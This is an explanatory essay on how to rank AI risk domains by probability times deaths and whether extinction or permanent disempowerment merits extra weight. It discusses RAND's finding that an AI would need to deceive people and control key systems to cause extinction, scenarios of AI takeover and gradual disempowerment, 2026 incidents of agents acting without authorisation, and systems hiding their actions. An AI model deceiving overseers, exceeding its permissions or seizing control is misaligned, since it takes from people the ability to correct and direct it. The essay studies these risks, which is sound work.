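# How much extra weight existential outcomes should get when AI risk domains are ranked

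## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI risk assessment means working out what harm an AI system could do or help people do, how likely that harm is, and how bad it would be. Developers assess their models before releasing them, independent evaluators test the same models, and regulators decide what evidence they want to see. None of them can examine everything, so they have to choose which kinds of harm to look at first. The choice is hardest when one kind of harm could kill a great many people and another could end humanity, or leave people alive but unable ever to regain control over their future. Should the second kind rank higher because of what it would end, beyond the number of people it would kill?

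### Why somebody has to rank

Time is the tightest constraint. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with outside assessment of the leading AI companies, assessment windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often shrink to days. The assessors also have a fraction of the computing power, staff and specialised tools that developers have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that with three weeks or less, evaluators can prompt a model and probe it for obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design a new test method, build the custom software that a harder test needs, or re-run a test that failed. If they spend two weeks on biological weapons, they have two weeks less for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

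Longer windows would reduce this problem but not remove it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists capabilities that evaluators need to check, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception and unconstrained autonomy, but acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out any of them. A test may find nothing only because the evaluators failed to elicit the capability. So work in a domain is never quite finished, and each domain could use more effort than anyone has available.

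The US National Institute of Standards and Technology says in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, that trying to eliminate every risk wastes scarce resources and that the highest risks should get the most urgent and thorough treatment. Developers already rank risks in this sense, though often without showing their reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 10% for how it prioritises severe and probable risks. The developer had named the domains where it thought severe harm most likely, but it had not described the scenarios it compared or explained in any detail why it ranked these domains highest.

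### Risk domains

A risk domain is a class of harm that AI could cause or enable and that assessors treat as one unit, such as biological weapons or loss of control. Assessors have not agreed on a list of domains. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 domains. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses five broad areas, one of which combines catastrophic and existential risks.

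The borders between risk domains are partly a matter of convention. Saeri and colleagues separate deliberate misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks from "dangerous capabilities", which could do harm through misuse, accident or an AI system pursuing its own goals. They admit that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Anyone can lower a domain's rank by splitting it in two, or raise it by merging two domains. Comparing specific events, each with a stated probability and death toll, is less open to such manipulation.

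### Probability times harm

The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and NIST similarly defines it as a composite of probability and magnitude. Neither definition requires multiplying the two. The World Internet Conference report, for example, sets its response priorities without a product, based on how often a harm occurs, how fast it spreads and how hard it would be to reverse. But multiplying is the simplest rule that puts every domain on one scale, and it is close to the advice in the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, which Saeri and colleagues summarise as prioritising by likelihood-weighted impact.

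With deaths as the measure of harm, the product gives expected deaths: the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, summed over the possible events in a domain. In symbols,

expected deaths = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

where each p is the probability of one event, each d is its death toll, and the events don't overlap. Take a domain with a 2% chance of an event that kills 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 100,000. The first contributes 20 expected deaths and the second 100, so the domain scores 120. Nobody predicts that 120 people will die. The figure is the average toll one would see if the same period could run many times over.

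Test results don't supply these probabilities directly. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. A model's high score on a virology exam doesn't show whether anyone wants to use the model for an attack, whether they could get the materials, or how many people would die if they succeeded. Someone has to estimate these before there is a probability to multiply.

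Using the product also keeps people from dismissing a risk merely because it is unlikely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) justifies its focus on loss of control by arguing that a very severe but unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one, and that losing control could be as severe as human extinction.

### Existential outcomes and bounded domains

An existential outcome is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the definition that most later writers start from, which already covered more than extinction. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which it cannot recover, and a civilization that survives but is locked into a terrible form. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could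 AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the first two and name permanent disempowerment as the third for AI. In that state humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never regain control over their own future.

Extinction is easy to recognise, but most people would want a ranking to include some other outcomes too. The sceptic Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks exactly what could be "similarly bad". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, offers some candidates. A war or pandemic might throw a much smaller humanity back to subsistence, with advanced civilization never re-emerging, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world.

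Greaves proposes that an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, and notes that philosophers dispute how bad premature extinction is. This definition is reasonable for her purpose but would be awkward for a ranking, because the ranker has to decide how bad extinction is relative to other disasters, and the definition already assumes an answer. It's safer to identify existential outcomes by what happens in them (everyone dies, civilization never recovers, people never regain control) and to argue about their weight separately.

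An existential outcome must be permanent, so losing control of an AI system does not yet count as one, because people may get control back. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a claim of permanence needs evidence beyond the evidence that the harm was severe, and that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Greaves adds that even someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would last. Permanence therefore enters a score as a further probability. If the chance that AI systems take control is 1%, and the chance that humans never regain it if they do is 10%, the probability of permanent disempowerment is 0.1%.

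In a bounded domain, by contrast, the worst credible event kills many people but leaves humanity able to recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same distinction between catastrophic risks, which threaten massive populations but allow eventual recovery, and existential risks, which do not allow recovery. The death toll alone doesn't determine whether an event is existential. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extraordinary mortality could still leave survivors with a viable path to recovery, whereas a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered.

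### A worked example

The figures in the following example are illustrations, not forecasts. The period is ten years, the world population is 8.2 billion, and each row describes a single event.

| Event | Probability over ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or radiological attack | 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe but survivable pandemic | 1% | 820 million | 8.2 million |
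| Extinction through loss of control | q | 8.2 billion | q × 8.2 billion |

The example assumes that the first two are bounded. Real biological risks may not be, since a bad enough pathogen might kill everyone or leave survivors who never rebuild, but excluding that possibility keeps the comparison simple.

Each probability should also cover only the risk that AI adds. Benthall argues that the direct hazard from an engineered virus is the virus itself, and that if such a virus is feasible, someone might make it without AI a little later. He is right that an AI ranking shouldn't include the whole probability of a pandemic. The objection applies much less to the third row, because people can lose control of an AI system only if one exists.

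The rank of loss of control depends on q, which is unknown. Loss of control ties with the attack when q × 8.2 billion equals 1,000, so q is about 1 in 8.2 million. It ties with the pandemic when q × 8.2 billion equals 8.2 million, so q is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. A domain's break-even probability is the probability of an existential outcome at which it scores the same as a given bounded domain, so these two values are the break-even probabilities for loss of control. Between them, loss of control ranks above the attack and below the pandemic. For example, at q = 0.01% it scores 820,000 expected deaths, which is 820 times the attack's score and a tenth of the pandemic's.

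Now suppose q is exactly 0.1%. Loss of control and the pandemic then each carry 8.2 million expected deaths, and a ranker who looks only at the score has no reason to assess one before the other. Should the domain that could end humanity's future still rank higher?

Bostrom's remark that existential risks are more serious than other kinds "for any fixed probability" compares equally likely risks, so it doesn't settle this. If extinction and the pandemic were equally likely, extinction would be worse on deaths alone, because it would kill ten times as many people. When their expected deaths are equal, extinction is 10 times less likely than the pandemic and about 410,000 times less likely than the attack, so its lower probability has already cancelled its higher toll. Any further priority has to come from something the death count leaves out. The pandemic leaves 7.4 billion people alive who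 can have descendants, while extinction leaves nobody, and according to the lost-future argument this makes extinction far worse than the deaths it involves. A ranker who accepts some version of this argument can express the extra priority as a number, the existential weight M. An existential outcome then counts as M times the deaths of everyone now alive, so M = 1 adds nothing.

### When nobody dies

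A count of deaths includes extinction but might miss permanent disempowerment. Suppose people hand over one consequential decision after another to AI systems, for good reasons each time, until they have lost their influence and any realistic way to get it back. If nobody dies in the process, the expected deaths are zero, and the domain ranks below an attack that kills 20,000 people even if the handover is nearly certain.

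Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into a part that comes with a civilization-scale catastrophe and a part that comes without one. They warn that the second part can't be left out unless someone explicitly assumes it to be zero. Ranking by deaths leaves it out without that explicit assumption. Multiplying the deaths by a large factor doesn't help, because an outcome with no deaths still scores zero. Someone has to state directly how many deaths the loss of humanity's control over its future is equivalent to, and there is no obvious source for that number. Saeri and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Their severity scale put authoritarian lock-in, a political order that nobody can dislodge, at the same level as more than a million deaths, though they acknowledge in a footnote that more than 100 million might be more accurate.

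### How far present lives go

Concern about extinction doesn't have to depend on counting people who don't exist yet. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, a post of October 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a calculation that counts only people now alive. Gowers, who had agreed to advise a new institute that wants to bring mathematicians into AI safety, writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, that is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.1% of 8.2 billion).

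The 0.1% must mean a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the total probability. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would instead save 820,000 expected lives. Gowers values a reduction in risk, while the table scores the whole risk. He doesn't claim to know how large the whole risk is, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position. His calculation does show that ordinary life-saving arithmetic can justify a lot of work on preventing extinction.

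It also narrows the range in which the extra weight makes a difference. At q = 1%, loss of control has 82 million expected deaths, ten times the pandemic's, so someone who cares only about people now alive already ranks it first. At q = 0.01%, it ranks above the pandemic only if it is weighted at more than ten times its expected deaths. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that opinions on the real probability vary, and a ranker can't tell how much M matters without at least a rough range for that probability.

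## Estimating how bad each domain could get, and how likely that is

Starting with severity is easier. Before estimating the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, a ranker can ask what would have to happen for a domain to cause either one. Physical limits would keep the death toll from some weapons short of extinction. Other domains could lead to one of these outcomes, but only through many steps, and the ranker has to estimate a probability for each step.

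### Chemical and radiological attacks

A poison gas kills only the people it reaches in a high enough concentration. It thins out as the wind carries it, and its victims don't pass it on, so killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as much gas. In the First World War, armies released about 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents and killed some 90,000 soldiers, which is more than a tonne per death.

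Later agents are far more toxic, and civilians have no masks, but single attacks have killed thousands at most. Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people. The sarin that the Aum Shinrikyo sect released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13. The deadliest chemical release was an industrial accident, the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal. It killed several thousand people within days, and the higher estimates, which include later deaths, run from 15,000 to 20,000.

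A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Spreading the material more widely lowers the dose each person gets, which works against the attacker. The record consists mostly of accidents. In the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died. Even for the Chernobyl reactor accident, a group of UN agencies projected in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation, though estimates for all of Europe are several times higher.

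So the 20,000 deaths in the worked example are already a pessimistic toll for a single attack. AI could make an attack more likely and might make one somewhat worse, but it couldn't make a gas reproduce the way a pathogen does. Matching the example's pandemic would take 41,000 attacks of that size, and governments would almost certainly respond after the first few.

### Pathogens and nuclear weapons

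A pathogen replicates, so the amount initially released doesn't limit how many people it can kill. The 1918 influenza, which arose naturally, killed somewhere between 1% and 5% of the world's population.

The number of nuclear warheads limits how many people the explosions can kill, but soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from any target. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Climate modellers disagree about the soot. Reisner and colleagues, who modelled a regional war, found that much less would reach the upper atmosphere.

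A catastrophe in either domain might therefore kill a large part of humanity. Killing everyone would be harder, because some people live on remote islands and in the Arctic.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, starting from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to refute it by looking for such a scenario. They considered only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count societal collapse as extinction. They gave no probability because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

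RAND examined nuclear war first. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the three ways RAND thought AI might cause one. A government could build AI into its nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who hold launch authority, or it could gain unauthorised control of the decision process. None of these led to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

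The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100%, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. Some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them after the people who run its power stations and data centres had died.

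The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people could move to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

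The team concluded that in every scenario the AI would fail unless it had all four of these: the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

These requirements can be treated as a chain of probabilities, although RAND did not put numbers on them. If each has a 10% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all four is 1 in 10,000. At 30% each, it is about 1 in 120. Two people who differ by a factor of three on each step would therefore differ by a factor of 81 on the result.

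The study's negative findings are weaker than its positive ones. One workable scenario is enough to show that extinction is possible, but three people's failure to find one doesn't rule it out, since a more capable AI might succeed. The team also assessed the methods mostly one at a time, though it acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them. For instance, a pathogen would not have to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. Still, the study is good evidence that extinction would take sustained and deliberate effort, so a ranker who assigns a high q should be able to say where that effort would come from.

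### Taking control without killing everyone

Critics of the study replied that it had tested the wrong thing, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone they mean to rule. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam. That was about 0.01% of the country's nine million people, not counting the soldiers who had died in the days before. An AI that had taken lasting control could cause extinction later or never. On this view, the AI's takeover would already be the catastrophe, because people would no longer decide their own future in either case.

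The critics are right that control is easier to achieve than extinction, because only two of RAND's four requirements for extinction apply to it. An AI that seeks control doesn't need extinction as its objective, and it doesn't have to run without human maintainers, since it can keep them at work.

Their historical example is less helpful for judging permanence. The Dutch got their country back within five years because armies elsewhere were still free to fight. After a worldwide takeover there would be no outside army, which is a good reason to fear that the takeover would last. But people might find weaknesses, or the AI systems might fail, so a ranker still has to multiply the estimate by the chance that the takeover lasts.

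The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports on a panel at which RAND researchers disagreed about how serious a threat AI poses. Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra did not think that AI currently posed an irreversible threat, and Kalra pointed to how resilient the human species has been. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott did see a threat to humanity's future, and noted that extinction isn't the only form it could take. Resilience is a strong argument against extinction but a weaker one against disempowerment, because a resilient population could live on indefinitely under a power it can't remove.

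### Losing control without an attack

Permanent disempowerment could also happen without a takeover, through the step-by-step handover of decisions described earlier (gradual disempowerment).

A tax authority could let an AI system select which returns to audit and, if the system did this well, extend it to assessments and appeals. Suppose the officials who used to do this work then retired and nobody trained successors. Ten years later, a minister might still have the legal right to switch the system off, but the state would stop collecting taxes if she did. If the same thing happened in banking, defence and the courts, with the systems depending on one another, elections might continue but have very little effect.

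No step in this scenario requires an AI to have a hostile objective or deceive anyone, so RAND's finding that extinction is hard to bring about has little bearing on it. Competition could drive the process, because a company or army that keeps slower human decision-makers may lose to one that doesn't.

There are also reasons to doubt that disempowerment would become complete. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A slow process also gives people many chances to notice and object, whereas a sudden takeover might give them none. But the risk is hard to judge because the last chance to reverse the process may look like all the earlier ones.

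Growing dependence on AI systems, an early step towards societies losing control to them, is easier to study than extinction. An assessor can ask whether an organisation could still do a job if its AI system were unavailable for a month, and whether the answer was different a year ago. But there is no record of societies losing control to AI systems from which to calculate how often such dependence becomes permanent.

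### How one catastrophe could lead to another

The worked example simplifies by treating the attack and the pandemic as bounded. RAND warns, in report passages quoted by The Sociable, that a collapsed society is more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survive the first one to rebuild.

Several such routes are conceivable. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity could bring down governments that control nuclear weapons. A state might respond to a chemical attack by attacking the wrong country. A government that has lost much of its staff might hand AI systems responsibilities it would otherwise have kept. Disasters don't normally lead to these outcomes, and most of these routes would need several further failures. But all of them are possible, so every domain has a q above zero.

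The size of this addition depends on the chance that an event, once it happens, leads to an existential outcome. If the pandemic has a 1% chance of happening and then a 1% chance of causing extinction, its q is 0.01%. That adds 820,000 expected deaths to its 8.2 million, a 10% increase.

For the attack, by contrast, the estimate depends heavily on the chance that it sets off events ending in extinction. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, multiplying it by the attack's own 5% probability gives a q of 1 in 2 million. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, that is 4,100 expected deaths, four times the number expected from the attack directly. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it adds only 41. Assessors have no evidence that can distinguish between those two chances.

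The chemical attack would need about a 2% chance of ending humanity to match the pandemic's expected deaths, and it's hard to see how one such attack in fifty would do that. A ranker can note the knock-on risk, check that it doesn't change the order, and leave it out of the score. If they include it, they should count it only under the event that starts the chain, not also under the domain where the chain ends.

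### What forecasters thought in 2022

Reasoning about mechanisms shows which steps matter but not how likely they are. For the probabilities, most people rely on the judgments of others. The most systematic comparison across domains comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions, and 80 experts on the various risks.

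*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure, which covered 59 questions. Participants first answered alone. Experts and superforecasters then discussed the questions in separate groups, which the organisers later merged for another round of argument and revision.

The organisers couldn't reward people in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicts the other experts' and superforecasters' answers, and those who predict them best score highest. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

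Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, defines the two terms the figures depend on. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humans within five years, so the pandemic in the worked example is at the threshold. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. This definition is slightly looser than RAND's, since Vermeer thinks a population of that size might recover.

The table shows median forecasts for 2100. In the last column, the experts in each row specialize in that row's risk, except in the bottom row, which covers all the specialists.

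| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction by AI five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe suggests they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% for nuclear weapons and 0.7% for pathogens. These percentages are rough because the medians come from separate questions. Even the more sceptical group's forecasts therefore support treating loss of control as the domain most likely to end in an existential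 outcome if it goes badly at all.

The experts' estimate for extinction by AI is eight times the superforecasters'. For pathogens it is 84 times as high, but only seven biorisk experts answered that question. According to Bridget Williams, who summarised the biological results, the organisers asked the extinction questions on pathogens in a separate survey, not the main tournament, because discussing them might have produced dangerous ideas. The survey answers had no written explanations, so nobody can check which arguments led to the gap.

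Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. This leaves open which group to believe.

One reason to discount the experts is that the organisers recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Such risks are a central concern of the effective altruism movement, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams warns that the biorisk experts do not represent their field. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the more worried ones.

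The superforecasters' advantage is also smaller than it seems. Their record covers questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has shown that their skill carries over to questions that resolve in eighty. They scored better at predicting other people's answers, and in both groups the people who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' lead came from predicting one another, which may show only that they are a small community who know each other's views.

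Two further findings make it unwise to be confident in any single figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Each estimate may therefore partly reflect a person's general sense of how dangerous the world is, as well as their knowledge of the domain. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among participants in the first study, who were more used to probabilities, but had no test to confirm this.

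The tournament's questions are also incomplete for ranking purposes, because they cover extinction but not permanent disempowerment. One argument participants gave for low probabilities was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. That argument doesn't apply to disempowerment. The total probability of an existential outcome from AI is at least as high as the probability of extinction, and could be much higher.

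### Later figures

The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of their main disagreements then was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in the period.

A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much this mattered. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, defined as either cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally large transformation, arrives by 2070. The median among the superforecasters who answered was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without the assumption. Among the experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. Someone ranking the domains who now considers such AI very likely by 2070 has a reason to start from the higher figures.

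More recent numbers are harder to use. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. This is much more pessimistic than the tournament's result, but it combines several outcomes, and a chance that AI will ever do this can't be turned into a chance for the next ten years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes the same problem with "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for personal estimates, which some people use to mean literal extinction and others use to include the collapse of civilization. Axios adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

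### The agent incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) acted without authorisation. These incidents show that the people responsible for a system can fail to keep it within the limits they set, which makes loss of control harder to dismiss as purely theoretical. But people remained in charge afterwards, so the incidents don't show how often such a failure becomes permanent.

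How far should they move q? An estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the question more definite. His argument concerns powerful AI systems that plan and act for themselves, and Hadshar lists the probabilities that he originally gave to its first four steps:

- by 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%);
- systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive (40%);
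- some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 14%. The two remaining steps are that the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. His overall estimate was 5%, which implies about 37% for these two steps combined. He later raised the overall estimate.

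If the incidents convinced someone that the third step is certain, the total would rise by a factor of two and a half, from 5% to about 12.5%. That is the largest increase this step can produce, and it is generous, since an agent that exceeds its permissions doesn't prove that safer designs are much harder to build. For someone who had given the third step only 1%, the same evidence could in principle multiply the total by a hundred. The incidents should therefore change a person's estimate a good deal if they mainly doubted that AI systems would ever disregard their instructions, but very little if they mainly doubted that a disobedient system could overpower humanity.

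Thorstad (2026) raises a different doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He finds that the leading arguments don't show that AI systems would even try to take power over all of humanity. Power is useful for nearly any goal, but that doesn't mean an agent will pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for permanent disempowerment only works if AI systems want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept disempowering all of humanity. He reviews known cases of AI systems that learned the wrong goal, such as one that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys instead, and finds none that comes close to this kind of power-seeking.

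Part of his evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A model can give the right answer in conversation and still act against that answer in the middle of a long task, and unauthorised actions by agents are a reason to take that possibility seriously. His main point still holds, because exceeding one's permissions is far less extreme than seeking permanent control over everyone, and evidence of the first is only slight evidence of the second.

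Known incidents may also be a misleading sample, because they are only the ones somebody noticed. A system that successfully hid its actions would not appear among them, so it would be a mistake to treat a run of incidents that all ended well as evidence that the next one will.

### Ranges for the worked example

The tournament's figures run to 2100, while the example covers ten years. A rough ten-year figure is half the increase between the forecasts for 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI rises from 0.0001% to 0.03%, or about 0.015% per decade. The experts' median rises from 0.02% to 1.1%, or about 0.54% per decade. These probabilities correspond to 1.2 million and 44 million expected deaths.

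The break-even probability against the pandemic was 0.1%. The two groups' estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure, so which domain ranks first depends on which group's estimate is used. Four months of argument did not settle that choice.

A range of 0.01% to 1% for q covers both groups' estimates and extends above the experts' to allow for developments since 2022. It isn't a confidence interval. The 20% of superforecasters who scored best on predicting other people's answers would put q at around 0.001%, and some researchers would put it well above 1%.

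The pandemic's probability also needs a range. The superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.1% per decade, a tenth of the 1% in the original example. Someone who trusts the experts more, or who expects AI to make such pathogens much easier to produce, might go up to 2%. For the attack, historical tolls suggest a range from 1,000 deaths to perhaps 50,000 in an unusually bad case, but its probability is still an illustration.

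| Event | Probability over ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or radiological attack | 1% to 10% | 1,000 to 50,000 | 10 to 5,000 |
| Severe but survivable pandemic | 0.1% to 2% | 820 million | 820,000 to 16.4 million |
| Extinction through loss of control | 0.01% to 1% | 8.2 billion | 820,000 to 82 million |
| Permanent disempowerment without mass death | above zero, no sound basis for a range | none | 0 |

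The attack ranks below the pandemic and extinction throughout these ranges, even without extra weight for existential outcomes, because its highest score is less than a hundredth of their lowest. The order of the other two depends on their probabilities and on that extra weight. If the pandemic has a 2% probability and q is only 0.01%, an existential outcome would have to count for more than 20 times its death toll for loss of control to rank first. If q is 1%, loss of control ranks first without extra weight, even against a pandemic with a 2% probability.

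## Why an existential outcome might count for more than its deaths

The lost-future argument is not the only reason to set the existential weight M above 1. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too early. The difference seems to be that extinction leaves no survivors. Philosophers disagree about why this matters, and some of their reasons apply less well to permanent disempowerment, because disempowered people can still have descendants.

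### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to say the opposite.

He would be wrong if only deaths counted. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing the rest would add only 82 million. His reason is that humanity could still last a very long time. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the surviving 1% recover, history so far may be a tiny fraction of all human history, and killing them would remove the rest. The comparison depends on that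 recovery, because if the survivors were too few or too scattered to rebuild, the 99% war would itself be an existential outcome and most of the future would already be lost.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would point to the happiness of all later generations. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care most about the highest achievements in science, art and progress towards a just worldwide community, and expect those achievements to come in future centuries.

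These groups could disagree sharply about disempowerment. Suppose AI systems kept people healthy and happy for a billion years but made every important decision themselves. A utilitarian might find little missing from this future, but someone who cares about achievement might think it lacked almost everything valuable, because people could no longer change their society and their science would no longer matter.

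### Counting the people who would never live

A year before Parfit's book, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated how many future people extinction would prevent, in an article on how smoke from a nuclear war could chill the planet. Some people had argued that killing everyone was only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million, which is also the ratio between extinction and the pandemic in the worked example. Sagan objected that this comparison left out everyone's descendants. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years, and a typical lifetime of ten million years for a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive populations, or some 500 trillion people yet to come. By this measure, the stakes in extinction are a million times greater than in a war that kills hundreds of millions.

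Sagan offered the figure for anyone who needed a numerical comparison, but he didn't think it captured the whole loss. He also mentioned culture, science, the planet's evolutionary history and the significance of the lives of our ancestors, who had contributed to their descendants' future.

Bostrom used a similar count in an argument about priorities. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and can do so for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are possible. That is 20 times Sagan's total, because Bostrom assumes a period 100 times as long and a population about a fifth as large. On his count, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save an expected 100 million lives, and so be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

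From this he concludes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb "maxipok" and doesn't regard it as absolute. The totals become far larger if one also counts people who might live in space, or minds that run on computers. This increases the danger of fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous stake outweighs any ordinary harm.

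In *The Precipice*, Ord also starts from the size of humanity's potential, but he gives two other reasons: each generation inherits its language, knowledge and institutions from earlier ones and has some duty to pass them on, and humans may be the only beings in the universe able to appreciate it. Andrew Leigh, an economist and serving Australian minister, summarises a later version of Ord's argument in the public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). In this version, a curve shows how valuable humanity's existence is at each moment, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. An ordinary disaster makes a dent in the curve, whereas extinction erases the rest of it.

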